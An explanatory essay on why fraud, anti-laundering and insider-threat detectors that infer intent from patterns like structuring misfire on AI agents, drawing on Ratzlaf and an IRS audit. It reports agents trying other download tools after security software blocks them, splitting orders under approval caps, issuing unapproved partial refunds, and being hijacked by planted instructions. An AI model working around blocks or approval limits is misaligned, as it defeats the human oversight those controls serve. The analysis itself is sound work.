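# Why detection rules built on human intent misfire on AI agents

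## What do fraud, laundering and insider-threat detectors look for?

Banks, payment companies and corporate security teams use software to detect stolen-card payments, money laundering and data theft by employees. Software cannot observe what a customer or an employee intends, so much of it infers intent from behaviour. Its designers choose intent signals, which are patterns that people with bad intentions tend to produce, and the software raises an alert when one appears.

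Suppose a man deposits 9,500 dollars in cash into his account on each of three consecutive days. US banks file a currency transaction report (CTR) when a person's cash transactions exceed 10,000 dollars in a day, so a clerk who notices the deposits will wonder whether he split up 28,500 dollars to avoid a report. Now suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers and tells it to keep each transfer under 10,000 dollars. The agent settles an invoice for 28,500 dollars with three transfers of 9,500. (The CTR rule does not apply to electronic transfers, but banks and companies set their own limits on those.) The two cases look much alike on a list of transactions. Both are threshold avoidance, which means keeping actions just below a limit that would trigger a report, a review or an approval. But the agent was following its instructions, and the amounts do not show why the company gave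 them.

An AI agent is software in which a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, repeatedly chooses actions and carries them out with tools such as a web browser, a command line or a payment account. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for, here the company. The man at the counter makes the plan and carries it out himself, so his conduct is at least some evidence of his plan. When an agent acts, any plan may belong to the principal, and part of the conduct may be a by-product of how the software works through a task.

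### What each kind of detector sees

Payment-fraud systems are meant to stop people from spending money that is not theirs. They examine each payment, including the amount, the card, the device and the shop. The minimum set by European payment rules includes checking for known stolen credentials, known fraud scenarios, signs of malware in the session and abnormal use of the customer's device. Commercial systems use much more data. Radar, the fraud tool of the payment company Stripe, weighs hundreds of factors for each payment and draws on data from millions of businesses, according to Stripe's *Risk insights*. Typical signals are a purchase from a device the customer has never used and a quick run of small charges, which thieves make to test which stolen card numbers still work. The response usually comes while the buyer waits. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, a Radar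 rule can allow the payment, block it, send it to a person for review, or request 3DS authentication, an extra step in which the buyer's bank checks that the buyer is the cardholder.

Anti-money-laundering monitoring covers longer periods. Launderers pass criminal proceeds through ordinary accounts to hide where the money came from, and a single transaction seldom gives them away. So a bank's system tracks deposits, withdrawals and transfers across an account, and the bank compares them with what it knows of the customer's business. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which US regulators coordinate their examinations of banks, publishes a long list of warning signs called *Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing "Red Flags"*. The list includes cash in amounts just below a reporting threshold, deposits of under 3,000 dollars into several accounts whose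 owner later pools the money and sends it abroad, and a customer who hesitates to proceed with a transaction after learning that the bank must report it. FFIEC adds that a red flag is a reason to look closer but is not by itself evidence of a crime.

FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* describes a process in which an investigator compares the flagged activity with the customer's file and recommends whether to report it, and a designated person or committee decides. Under the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA), a bank that knows, suspects or has reason to suspect wrongdoing in transactions of 5,000 dollars or more must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau. It has 30 days to file, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. This period starts when a reviewer judges the activity suspicious, not when the software flags it, because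 an inheritance or a house sale can trigger the same flag. The bank may not tell the customer about the report, and it does not have to establish that a crime took place, which is law enforcement's job.

Insider-threat monitoring covers people who already hold a valid login. It uses data on log-ins, file access, database queries and activity on work computers to look for signals such as an employee opening records unrelated to the job, or doing so at odd hours. Banks also watch for older signals. FFIEC's red flags for bank staff include overriding a hold on a suspicious account and being reluctant to take a vacation, presumably because a stand-in might discover misconduct.

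Endpoint detection software watches the processes on a single computer and blocks or reports those that resemble an attack. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers*, a security company's analysis of data from its own product, describes several signals, including a process that decrypts the login data stored in a browser, a script that writes a file into the folder of programs that start with the computer, and a switch to a second download tool after the software has blocked the first. The file in the startup folder can give an intruder a way back in after a restart. Some of Sophos' rules block the action at once, while others silently record it so that analysts can see it together with other events. A serious enough alert leads to a call with a human analyst. Sophos wrote these rules with human intruders in mind, but by June 2026 coding agents were triggering some of them.

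Cases about employees tend to move more slowly. Aviv Nahum, head of the firm Above Security, complained in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) that most organisations work out what happened only after the personnel or legal department has raised a concern. The article discusses the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's first revision of its insider-threat guide since 2020. The new edition covers the use of AI to deceive employees, but not AI agents that themselves have access inside the organisation.

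### Rules, baselines and scores

Detectors in all these fields turn data into alerts by one of three methods, or a mixture of them. The simplest is a fixed rule, which fires when an event meets a condition that someone wrote in advance. FFIEC's examples for cash include a filter for transactions between 7,000 and 10,000 dollars, and another for deposits of around 3,000 dollars that add up to about 30,000 within 15 days. Each of the man's three deposits would trigger the first filter, but their total is 1,500 dollars too low for the second. A bank whose only cash filter fired above 10,000 dollars a day would miss him, and FFIEC advises banks to check for this gap.

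Officials set reporting thresholds and can change them. In September 2026 FinCEN renewed an order for certain money services businesses, such as cheque cashers and remittance shops, in parts of eight counties near the Mexican border. Orrick's *FinCEN reissues geographic targeting order for money services businesses along southwest border* (2026) explains that these businesses must report cash transactions between 1,000 and 10,000 dollars until March 2027. A 5,000-dollar cash transaction at such a shop therefore triggers a currency report in the covered parts of El Paso but not in Chicago. The news service MLex reported that FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, told lawmakers who wanted a higher national limit that senior Treasury officials were discussing it.

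A behavioural baseline is a record of what is normal for a user, account or machine, and the system scores deviations from it. The *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk*, a handbook from Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Division, recommends that organisations set baselines for both their networks and their workforce. The scores depend heavily on whose behaviour the system treats as normal. FFIEC describes a cheque-cashing business that regularly deposits large sums of cash, although such businesses normally withdraw cash to pay their customers. The account looks ordinary compared with its own history but very odd compared with similar businesses.

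Trained scores come from statistical models that learn from past cases which combinations of features went with fraud. Radar's score is one example, and Stripe feeds payments that merchants mark as fraudulent back into its models. The firm using the score must choose a cut-off above which it blocks or reviews payments. In practice, firms can combine these methods. Stripe offers hand-written rules, lists of trusted customers, a trained score and a queue for human review in one product.

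These detectors were designed around human behavior. According to Payment Expert's *Why agentic payments challenge every fraud model*, a trade-press feature based on interviews with vendors, the designers of laundering controls assumed a person with routines, whom a bank can profile and compare with similar people. A machine does not sleep or keep to a working week. This difference affects baselines most, though the companies that sell them disagree. Exabeam's *Modernizing the CERT Insider Threat Framework for the Agentic Enterprise* argues that agents require baselines, and gives a hypothetical example. An employee uses an approved AI assistant that works with the employee's own permissions. Over several weeks, the assistant starts to open datasets from other departments, sometimes after hours. Each request is valid, so fixed rules raise no alert, and only the baseline detects the change.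 This is plausible, but the example does not establish whether an attacker had taken control of the assistant or the employee had simply given it a bigger job, and the baseline would look the same in both cases.

### How much an alert is worth

A detector can catch most wrongdoers and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. For example, a hypothetical bank has 10,000 business accounts, and the owners of 100 of them split transfers for dishonest reasons, to stay under a review limit. A rule that flags transfers just below the limit catches 60 of those 100 accounts, but it also flags 198 of the 9,900 innocent ones.

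Recall is the share of guilty cases that a detector flags, here 60 per cent. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags, here 2 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are guilty, here 60 out of 258, or about 23 per cent. Precision is low despite the small false-positive rate because innocent cases outnumber guilty ones by 99 to 1.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a pattern appears among the guilty than among the innocent. Here it is 60 per cent divided by 2 per cent, or 30. It measures what the pattern itself contributes, apart from how common guilt was to begin with:

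odds of guilt after the alert = odds of guilt before it × likelihood ratio

The odds before the alert are 1 to 99. Multiplied by 30 they become 30 to 99, which is the same 23 per cent.

Now suppose some of the innocent businesses hand their payments to agents with a cap on each transfer, and the pattern then appears in 6 per cent of innocent accounts instead of 2. The rule flags 594 innocent accounts along with the same 60 guilty ones, so the likelihood ratio drops to 10 and precision to about 9 per cent. Recall, the rule and the behaviour of the guilty are all unchanged.

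A real bank can only estimate such figures, because it reports suspicions for others to investigate, and many of its alerts are never confirmed or ruled out. Insider-threat teams have a similar difficulty, since nearly everyone they watch is an authorised user doing ordinary work. Mika Aalto of the security-training firm Hoxhunt told SecureWorld that the task resembles finding "needles in boxes of needles".

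### What "intent" refers to

The traditional model of the insider threat "was built around intent", according to a sponsored post that the training company QA placed with ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors. The post is opinion, and QA has a service to promote, but the description fits most of the signals above. However, "intent" has at least three uses, and people arguing about agents can switch between them without anyone noticing.

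In law, intent is a person's purpose. Structuring, a crime in the US, means arranging cash transactions to keep a bank from having to report them. Because the crime depends on that purpose, FinCEN tells banks in its *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) that amounts near $10,000 do not by themselves require a suspicious activity report.

Engineers may also use "intent" to mean an agent's goal, the outcome its actions tend towards. In one case from Sophos, an agent that kept trying blocked download methods was fetching a Python installer from the official site. An observer can work out that goal from the commands without assuming that the software has a mind, let alone a guilty one.

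In the payments business, intent often means the task a user authorised. Payment Expert reports that Mastercard's Know Your Agent scheme uses cryptographic tokens to bind an agent to a specific mandate and "verifies intent and consent". The scheme checks whether the cardholder asked for the task, not why they wanted it.

All of these can differ within a single payment. The finance manager who wrote the supplier agent's instructions might have wanted to keep certain invoices away from the director, who must sign anything above 10,000 dollars. The manager's purpose would then be bad, but the agent's goal, to pay each invoice in transfers under the limit, would be the same as under an honest manager. Whether the company authorised the task would depend on what the finance manager had the authority to order.

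A monitor reviewing those transfers can treat the repeated 9,500-dollar amounts as a proxy for motive, and the pattern's likelihood ratio measures how strong that evidence is. It can also look at the outcome, which is that one supplier received 28,500 dollars in total, however the payments were split. An outcome rule fires on a result like this, whatever the motive. The CTR requirement is an outcome rule, since a bank adds up a person's cash transactions for the day and reports any total over 10,000 dollars, whether or not the money is legitimate. A company could similarly require a second signature once its agent's payments to any one supplier pass 10,000 dollars in a week.

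An authorisation record is evidence of what a principal permitted an agent to do: the permitted payees, the maximum amount, the expiry date and who gave the instruction. For the supplier agent, it would show whether anyone with the authority had approved splitting invoices, but not the manager's reasons. It also settles only the questions its terms cover. Payment Expert raises the question of whether an agent that pays at three in the morning to get the best out of a subscription cycle is still within its user's mandate. If the mandate is only "manage my subscriptions", the record doesn't settle the question.

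## Why does staying under a limit count as evidence against a person?

A cash deposit of 9,500 dollars is legal, and three of them on consecutive days may be legal too. They look suspicious because of an inference about how the customer arrived at them, and that inference depends on four assumptions. The customer knew that the bank reports cash deposits above 10,000 dollars. He chose the amounts rather than depositing whatever cash he had that day. He accepted some inconvenience to do so, such as making three trips to the bank instead of one. And he had no other likely reason to split the money.

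The first two links are necessary conditions, because nobody can try to avoid a report he has never heard of, and a shopkeeper who happens to take in 9,500 dollars a day has not arranged his deposits to stay under the limit. The last two work by elimination. People seldom go to trouble for nothing, so if the customer gained nothing from the extra trips except avoiding a report, that was probably why he made them.

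Waldemar Ratzlaf's conduct in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) fits all four. In October 1988 he lost 160,000 dollars playing blackjack on credit at a Reno casino. He returned a week later with 100,000 dollars in cash. An official told him that the casino would have to report a cash payment over 10,000 dollars, but could accept a cashier's cheque for the whole debt without a report. The casino lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to nearby banks. There he learned that banks also report large cash transactions, so he bought cheques for 9,500 dollars each, each from a different bank. At some banks he and his wife tried to buy one cheque each, but cancelled when they were told that the two purchases together would have to be reported. He then returned to the casino and paid 76,000 dollars, the value of eight cheques.

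One large cheque would have suited the casino just as well, so Ratzlaf gained nothing by going to several banks except that none of them filed a report. He admitted that this was his purpose, but the government did not claim that the cash came from crime. Staying under a limit can therefore show that a person wanted to avoid a report without showing that he had a crime to hide, and a bank looking for launderers needs to establish both.

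Inconvenience can make a signal much stronger. At the hypothetical bank described earlier, transfers just under the limit had a likelihood ratio of 30. Suppose that 10 per cent of customers who want to dodge a report, but only one in a thousand of the others, spread deposits just under the limit over several branches in a single afternoon. A rule that looks for the branch-hopping misses most of the dodgers, but its likelihood ratio is 100, because hardly anyone does this without a reason. (An AI agent working under a payment cap spends almost nothing on a third transfer, so its extra transfers carry little of this weight.)

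### The duty to report and the crime of evading it

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970, when criminals were increasingly using banks to move their money. The Treasury could have required both banks and their customers to file currency transaction reports (CTRs), but it required only banks to do so. A bank files a CTR when a person's cash deposits total more than 10,000 dollars in a day, including cash that others deposit on that person's behalf. The bank adds up withdrawals separately. Deposits of 6,000 and 5,000 dollars on a Thursday therefore lead to a report, while deposits of 8,000 on Thursday and 7,000 on Friday do not.

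Launderers began to get round the rule by turning drug money into cheques in small amounts, and federal appeals courts in several parts of the country did not regard this as a crime, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*, an archived page from its manual for prosecutors. Congress closed the gap in 1986 with section 5324 of Title 31. The current text, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* in the U.S. Code, forbids anyone, "for the purpose of evading" the reports, to cause a bank to omit one or file a false one, or to structure a transaction, help someone else do so, or attempt it.

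The regulations define structuring broadly. FinCEN explains that it can involve any amount of cash, at any number of banks, over any number of days, and the total need not pass 10,000 dollars at any one bank on any one day. It also covers people who act on behalf of others. The conduct alone therefore cannot separate legal cases from illegal ones, and the difference depends on purpose. The man with three deposits of 9,500 dollars has committed a felony if he split up a larger sum to avoid a report, but he has done nothing wrong if he was banking each day's takings.

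The maximum sentence for structuring is five years in prison. It rises to ten if the person was also breaking another federal law, or if the offense was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year. The government can also take the money.

### What the government has to prove

Ratzlaf admitted that he knew about the banks' duty and meant to get round it, but he argued on appeal that he could be guilty only if he also knew that splitting the money was illegal. The penalty clause at that time applied to people "willfully violating" the law. The trial judge had told the jurors that they did not need to find that he knew this, and they convicted him. In January 1994 the Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four.

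The government had argued that trying to avoid a report was wrongful enough by itself, because structuring is "not the kind of activity that an ordinary person would engage in innocently". This amounts to asserting the fourth link as a general rule. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the majority, responded with examples. A small-business owner might take 9,500 dollars to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once, because she thinks reports make a tax audit more likely. Others might fear that word of a report would attract burglars, or might want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. Ginsburg also cited an 1873 case about a two-cent stamp duty on cheques of 20 dollars or more, in which the Court had found nothing fraudulent in paying a 20-dollar debt with two 10-dollar cheques.

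Everyone in these examples stayed under the limit on purpose. The examples weaken the inference from that purpose to a worse one, some more than others. Fear of burglary has nothing to do with the government, but the business owner is trying to keep tax inspectors away, and a reader may want to see her accounts before calling her innocent. Justice Harry Blackmun argued in dissent that anyone who splits up tens of thousands of dollars to avoid a report already knows that the law regulates large cash transactions, and is deliberately withholding information the government is entitled to.

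Congress sided with the dissenters within the year. Since 23 September 1994, section 5324 has had its own penalty clause, which omits the word "willfully". The U.S. Department of Justice describes the months between the ruling and this change as a serious setback, when prosecutors had to drop many pending cases because investigators had not collected evidence that the defendants knew structuring was a crime.

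TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017) sets out what the government must establish now. (TIGTA is the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, the watchdog for the Internal Revenue Service, or IRS.) There are three elements:

- the person carried out acts of structuring;
- the person knew that banks must report cash transactions above 10,000 dollars;
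- the person acted with the intent to evade that requirement.

The inference starts from the second element and concludes with the third. Cost and the lack of another reason are not elements, but a prosecutor can use them to persuade a jury of intent when the defendant has not admitted it. The Supreme Court's majority accepted this method in 1994, noting that jurors may infer what a defendant knew from what he did.

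The person's reason for wanting to avoid the report no longer matters in law. A depositor who splits his cash to avoid a report that a burglar might hear about has the forbidden purpose, even though his reason is harmless. A shopkeeper whose insurance covers no more than 10,000 dollars of cash on the way to the bank lacks that purpose if she splits her deposits only to stay within her coverage. She may know about the reports, and she chooses her amounts and makes extra trips. Only the fourth link is missing, because she would make the same deposits if banks reported nothing.

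### What the IRS found when it acted on the pattern

The government can also take money through civil forfeiture, without convicting the owner of anything. A judge issues a seizure warrant if there is probable cause. To keep the money, the government must then show that a violation more likely than not occurred. For several years the IRS's Criminal Investigation division used this process on people whose bank records looked like structuring.

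TIGTA drew a random sample from 431 closed investigations of this kind, with seizures in fiscal years 2012 to 2014, and had 301 cases left after dropping five that did not belong. The auditors could determine where the money came from in 278 cases. In 252 of those, or 91 per cent, they found no evidence that the money came from a crime or that the owner had used it in one. The other 26 involved offences such as drug dealing, illegal gambling and bank fraud. Most of the 252 were businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as restaurants, petrol stations, jewellers and scrap-metal dealers. Investigators established tax violations in 21 of the 252 cases, and the government kept 17.1 million dollars from the remaining 231.

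The pattern therefore correctly pointed to a criminal in about 9 per cent of these seizures, or 17 per cent if the tax cases count. The true share could be higher, because in most of the 231 cases TIGTA found no sign that investigators had looked for a tax crime, and it thought many of the patterns suggested tax avoidance.

The sample consists of seizures, not alerts, which limits what it can show about bank software. Investigators had already handled each case, and a judge had issued a warrant in 282 of the 301. This screening probably left a more guilty group than the one a bank's filter flags. But there was also pressure toward a less guilty group. According to TIGTA's summary of the audit, the Justice Department had encouraged "quick hits", in which agents seized money and settled fast instead of working on slower cases against drug traffickers and launderers. The sample also left out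 criminal forfeitures, which may have included some of the more serious cases. Nobody counted the businesses that banked in the same way and kept their money, so the audit cannot be used to calculate a false-positive rate or a likelihood ratio.

TIGTA examined warrant applications or similar papers from 235 cases, which show what the investigators relied on. In 209 cases, the papers listed cash transactions between 9,000 and 10,000 dollars, and in 203 they listed transactions on consecutive days. But 68 files also listed some transactions above 10,000 dollars. Since 209 and 68 add up to 277, at least 42 of the 235 files must have contained both kinds. A customer who sometimes makes transactions large enough to be reported is not trying very hard to avoid reports, unless he learned of the limit partway through.

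In another overlapping group of 87 files, the bank had reported the customer because smaller transactions on the same day added up to more than $10,000. Investigators call this "imperfect structuring". It fits someone who knows about the limit but not that the bank adds up the day's transactions, and it also fits a shop that went to the bank twice on a busy day.

Interviews with bank staff, which contributed to 93 of the files, provided better evidence. A teller might remember that a customer took back some of the cash on hearing that it came to more than 10,000 dollars, or cancelled the transaction because of the form. Unlike a list of amounts, such a memory bears directly on what the customer knew and chose. Most of the files lacked the customer's side. Investigators had interviewed the owner before the seizure and used the answers to support it in only six of the 235 files, so the judges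 who approved the warrants had little information about other reasons for the pattern.

Agents usually asked the owners afterwards, and TIGTA obtained records of 229 interviews. It counted how many owners knew that large cash transactions require some kind of form, and how many admitted keeping transactions under 10,000 dollars on purpose. Its totals give four groups:

| | Admitted staying under 10,000 dollars on purpose | Did not admit it |
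|---|---|---|
| Knew about a form | 141 | 25 |
| Did not know, or the record was unclear | 25 | 38 |

By their own account, 62 per cent of the owners satisfied the first two links. The inference was therefore a fairly good guide to what people were doing, and far better at that than at finding criminals. The 25 owners in the lower left are odd, since most of them deliberately stayed under a limit without knowing about the form. Some people in the sample said that a friend or a bank employee had told them to keep below 10,000 dollars, which may be how a person learns the number without the reason for it.

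The admissions need some caution, because an owner who said he stayed under 10,000 dollars was not necessarily saying that he did it to avoid a report. Agents told 110 of the 229 owners about the seizure only at the end of the interview, and did not tell another 60 at all. They advised only five owners of their rights. People who think they have nothing to fear may answer questions freely and carelessly.

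In 54 of the 229 cases, the owner gave an explanation that TIGTA considered reasonable, such as depositing business takings, withdrawing cash to buy stock, or keeping within the terms of an insurance policy. The auditors could confirm that an investigator had considered or checked the explanation in only 11 of those cases. Another 30 owners gave reasons that were harder to check or less helpful to them, including personal safety, bank fees and the nuisance of filling in forms. Wanting to avoid the forms is a reason to avoid the report itself, so it is close to a confession under section 5324, even though the motive is trivial. Another 39 owners said they wanted to keep their transactions from the government, including one who "wanted to stay off the IRS's radar".

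Hardly any of these explanations reached a judge. In a forfeiture suit over $261,974 in an Alabama federal court, the owner of a car dealership denied structuring and said the business routinely made deposits under $10,000. Under the settlement, the dealership got nothing back and the prosecutor agreed not to bring charges. In another case from the same IRS field office, the evidence indicated that a gun dealer had structured $940,000 in deposits to avoid an audit. Agents seized $500,000 from him and returned $450,000. Of the 252 owners whose money was legal, only one took her case to judgment. She won because the government had missed a filing deadline, so the court did not have to decide what her deposits showed.

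An appeals court considered an innocent explanation in an earlier case, *United States v. Dollar Bank Money Market Account* (1992), which the U.S. Supreme Court cited in Ratzlaf. The recipient of a large cash gift had deposited it in stages of under 10,000 dollars. The donor was an eccentric old woman who kept hundreds of thousands of dollars in her house, and the recipient claimed to be protecting her privacy and to be worried about burglars. The court refused to let the government win without a trial, because a jury could believe this explanation. The ruling did not establish that the explanation was true, but it shows that a case can depend heavily on a fact that no list of deposits contains.

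The IRS replied that TIGTA's audit was wrong to distinguish between legal and illegal sources of money, because structuring cases "are not required to be tied to illegal source of funds". The IRS was right about the law. Section 5324 does not mention the source of the money, and most of the owners had admitted at least part of what the offence requires. TIGTA answered that the IRS's own manual gives the purpose of its seizures as disrupting criminal enterprises, and that 231 of the owners were not known to have committed any crime apart from the alleged structuring.

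In October 2014 the IRS stopped pursuing structuring cases over legally earned money except in unusual circumstances. Starting in June 2016, it sent about 1,860 letters telling owners how to ask for their money back. Structuring is still an offence regardless of where the money came from.

### What banks must report, and whether the limit will rise

Banks make the same inference earlier, when they decide whether to file a SAR. In October 2025, FinCEN and four other regulators issued guidance that an amount near 10,000 dollars does not by itself require one. In terms of the four links, an amount that looks chosen is not enough without some reason to think the customer chose it because of the report.

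The guidance does not change the underlying rules. Banks must still run programmes that can detect structuring, and they may still use automated monitoring, so a filter can keep flagging deposits of 9,500 dollars. The guidance clarifies how much a reviewer needs before turning a flag into a report. A teller's memory of a customer taking back 600 dollars at the mention of a form would presumably be enough, while three similar deposits from a shop that takes in about that much each day would presumably not be. Many cases between these two remain unclear, because the test for filing, "reason to suspect", is low and the regulators did not say how much extra information meets it. They did remove one possible incentive to over-report by confirming that a bank need not document a decision not to file.

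In a letter of 9 June described by the law firm Orrick (2026), House Republicans asked FinCEN to raise the thresholds for both CTRs and SARs. They put the cost of complying with the Bank Secrecy Act at 59 billion dollars a year across the financial sector, and complained that enforcement leads firms to protect themselves from liability instead of looking for laundering. A related rule proposal that FinCEN's director discussed with lawmakers in July did not include the change (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). By mid-September the Treasury was still considering it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that higher limits might also take account of how long a bank has known a customer, but PYMNTS's summary of his remarks, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026), quotes no new figure.

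These two ideas would affect the inference differently. The CTR threshold dates from the 1970s, and as prices rise, more shops ordinarily take in around 9,000 dollars, so a deposit of that size becomes weaker evidence. Raising the limit to 20,000 dollars, say, would clear those shops of suspicion, but it would bring suspicion on customers whose ordinary deposits come to 19,000. The length of the relationship affects the odds of guilt before any alert, and it also affects the fourth link. A bank that has handled a shop's cash for twenty years can compare this week's deposits with the shop's usual takings, and may already know about the insurance policy.

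## How do AI agents produce the same patterns innocently?

Payments just under a limit count against a person because he probably knew about the limit, chose the amounts to fit it, went to some trouble and had no other likely reason. All four inferences are weaker when an AI agent makes the payments.

Many bank customers have never heard of currency transaction reports, so knowledge of the 10,000-dollar limit sets some people apart. It hardly distinguishes AI agents, because language models learn from public text that includes plenty about the rule, and most agents could explain it if asked. That knowledge therefore doesn't help a bank work out why a particular agent paid 9,500 dollars. The limit that shapes an agent's payments is more often a number in its instructions, which may not explain the number's purpose.

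An agent can also overspend because the limit it is working from is out of date. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an imaginary company that authorises an agent to spend up to 20,000 dollars on servers, then realises that it meant 10,000 and corrects the figure in its access system while the agent is still negotiating. The agent read its limit only once, at the start, so it closes a deal above the new one. A human buyer who did this after hearing about the change would be defying the company, but nobody had told the agent.

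An agent chooses amounts in the sense that the model writes a figure into a payment request. But a hard cap leaves it few options, whereas the man at the counter could have deposited any part of his cash. Some figures come from errors rather than choices. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce by AI agents, points out that an agent can reason correctly about a trade and still send the wrong transaction because of an encoding or unit conversion error.

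Making extra payments takes an agent almost no effort, so a rule can treat them as a sign of bad intent only by assuming the agent had no other reason to make them. This assumption is the one that fails most often, because agents have several ordinary reasons to split payments, repeat them and work around obstacles.

### Ordinary causes of suspicious patterns

Many agents keep their payments under a limit because someone set one, and some wallets and payment standards are designed for this. The owner of a Coinbase wallet for agents can set a maximum spend per call and per session, which the agent cannot change. Circle's *Custom policies*, a guide to another such wallet, requires anyone who sets a global limit to choose caps per transaction, day, week and month. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a technical standard for purchases by agents, lets a user approve constraints in advance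 and have the agent buy within them unattended. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists an amount range among those constraints.

This explains why the payments stay below the limit, but not why they come so close to it. One reason is that people tend to set a budget near the price they expect to pay. *ComboShoppingBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) deliberately does the same in its 291 simulated shopping tasks. For each task, the researchers found a basket of goods that would satisfy the request, worked out its price with the best coupons, and set the budget around that price. An agent that shops well on these tasks therefore spends close to the limit. Some budgets were targets, such as "around" a certain sum, and an agent that spent far less than the target failed the task.

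Splitting work into batches brings amounts close to a limit even when the limit is unrelated to the price. If an agent fills each order with as many items as its cap allows, the unused part of the cap is always less than the price of one more item. With a cap of 500 dollars and items that cost less than 25 dollars each, every full order comes to more than 475 dollars. That puts it in the top 5 per cent of the permitted range, where a reviewer would look for people dodging the limit.

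Some agents discover a limit only by hitting it. Fireblocks' *x402 agent spending controls*, a guide for companies whose agents pay from digital-asset accounts, explains that the agent has no spending cap in its own code and that the company's policy rules enforce the limits from outside. Such an agent might request 1,440 dollars, receive a rejection and then try 480. A bank customer who takes back some of his cash when a teller mentions a form gives strong evidence of structuring, but the agent may only be responding to an error message.

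In harmless settings, agents also try something else when a step fails. In a test from *ComplexMCP* (2026), a user asked an agent to buy seedless grapes from an online shop. Searches for "seedless grapes" and then "grapes" returned nothing, so the agent asked for a list of the shop's categories. If security software blocks an agent's download tool, the same habit leads it to try a second one, and Sophos treats that switch as a sign of an attack. An intruder who switches tools usually knows that something is trying to stop him. An agent gets an error whether the tool was blocked or broke, and unless the error message makes clear that the action is forbidden, the agent has little basis for telling which happened.

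Sometimes a tool call times out and the agent receives no message. According to *RetryBench* (2026), the call may have failed before doing anything, may still be running, or may have finished without the result being visible yet. Retrying completes the task if the call failed, but otherwise creates a duplicate. Checking first does not always show which happened. In the simulated tools of *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), one social network can take up to three minutes to list a new post, so an agent that checks after one minute may find nothing and post again. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a reference that lets the receiving system recognise and ignore a repeated request, but only one of the four simulated social networks supports them. On a payment account, retries can produce several identical charges within a minute, which looks much like a thief testing a stolen card.

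Agents differ in how readily they pay twice for the same thing. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) includes nine requests to pay again for data the agent has already bought. Of two Anthropic models, Opus 5.5 declined all nine and Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. A repeated payment is therefore much less surprising from some agents than from others, but a bank does not normally know which model its customer uses.

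Agents also work with other people's credentials. *SoK* discusses agents that hold wallet credentials, payment-account secrets and cryptographic keys. If an agent logs in with a customer's password from an unfamiliar machine in a data centre, the bank sees what it would see after a theft, even though the customer shared the password on purpose. It could also be a real theft, because an attacker can plant instructions that lead an agent to misuse its credentials. FICO's *How Fraud Defences Must Evolve to Protect Agentic Commerce* adds that one agent may pass a task to a second, which passes it to a third, so the payment comes from software several steps removed from the person who asked for it. AP2 requires an agent that buys unattended to sign with its own key, which the user's advance approval names. A merchant can then check that this agent has permission, which isn't possible with a shared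 password.

Speed is the simplest case. A person cannot start hundreds of transactions in a few seconds, so fraud systems have long treated such bursts as a warning. FICO notes that an authorised agent can do this legitimately at any hour. An agent that pays through a programming interface also leaves none of the traces of a person handling a device, which some systems use to recognise the customer. Banks do not yet have a baseline for normal agent behaviour either. FICO sells fraud software, including a product for each of these problems, but its point about speed does not depend on that. A thief's script is also fast, so a bank that relaxes its speed rules for agents has to be sure it is dealing with an authorised agent.

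### An order for twelve chairs

A pattern with an innocent cause can still do harm. An office manager might ask an agent to buy 12 chairs at 120 dollars each, 1,440 dollars in all. The agent's instructions cap each order at 500 dollars, which is enough for four chairs. The agent therefore places three orders of 480 dollars each.

In one version of the story, the cap only limits the size of each order. The company pays with a virtual card that holds 500 dollars and refills after each purchase. The director has already approved all 12 chairs, and nobody meant the cap to trigger a review. Splitting the purchase into three orders is the obvious way to buy the chairs, and a human clerk with the same card would do it too.

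In the other version, the company requires the director's approval for orders above 500 dollars. Whoever set up the agent gave it the same instruction, a cap of 500 dollars per order, but left out the reason. The agent places the same three orders of 480 dollars, and the chairs arrive before the director has a chance to ask whether the office needs them.

The instructions, the orders and the agent's goal are the same in both versions, and nobody was trying to avoid the director. An investigator looking for a bad motive would correctly find none. But if she closed the case for that reason in the version with the approval rule, the company would still have a control that any large purchase can bypass.

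Explaining the rule to the agent might not be enough. If the instructions read "orders above 500 dollars need the director's approval", an agent that splits a larger purchase into orders of 480 dollars still complies with the wording. A human clerk would probably suspect that the director cared about the size of the whole purchase and might ask, as might some agents.

Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues describe a similar failure in *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026). Their hypothetical agent buys office supplies and needs approval for any purchase above 100 dollars. It also may not spend more than 250 dollars a day. It makes three purchases of 90 dollars, each under the approval limit, but the total of 270 dollars breaks the daily limit. They argue, correctly as a matter of logic, that no check on single purchases could catch this, however accurate, because no single purchase contains the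 necessary information. This agent broke a rule about the total, whereas the company with the chairs had written no such rule, so its agent arguably didn't break any.

Some experimental evidence suggests that agents trim a request to fit a limit when they should pass it on. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which an operator asked a customer-support agent for an immediate refund of 1,200 dollars, although the agent's role allowed no more than 500 dollars per call. The agent should have referred the request to someone with more authority, but in 9 of 60 trials it paid a partial refund within the limit, which the customer had not agreed to. When the refund tool had no built-in limit, a refund went through in 54 of 60 trials. The enforced limit prevented every payment above 500 dollars, but some of the remaining failures were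 payments within the limit that an auditor could mistake for the first part of a split.

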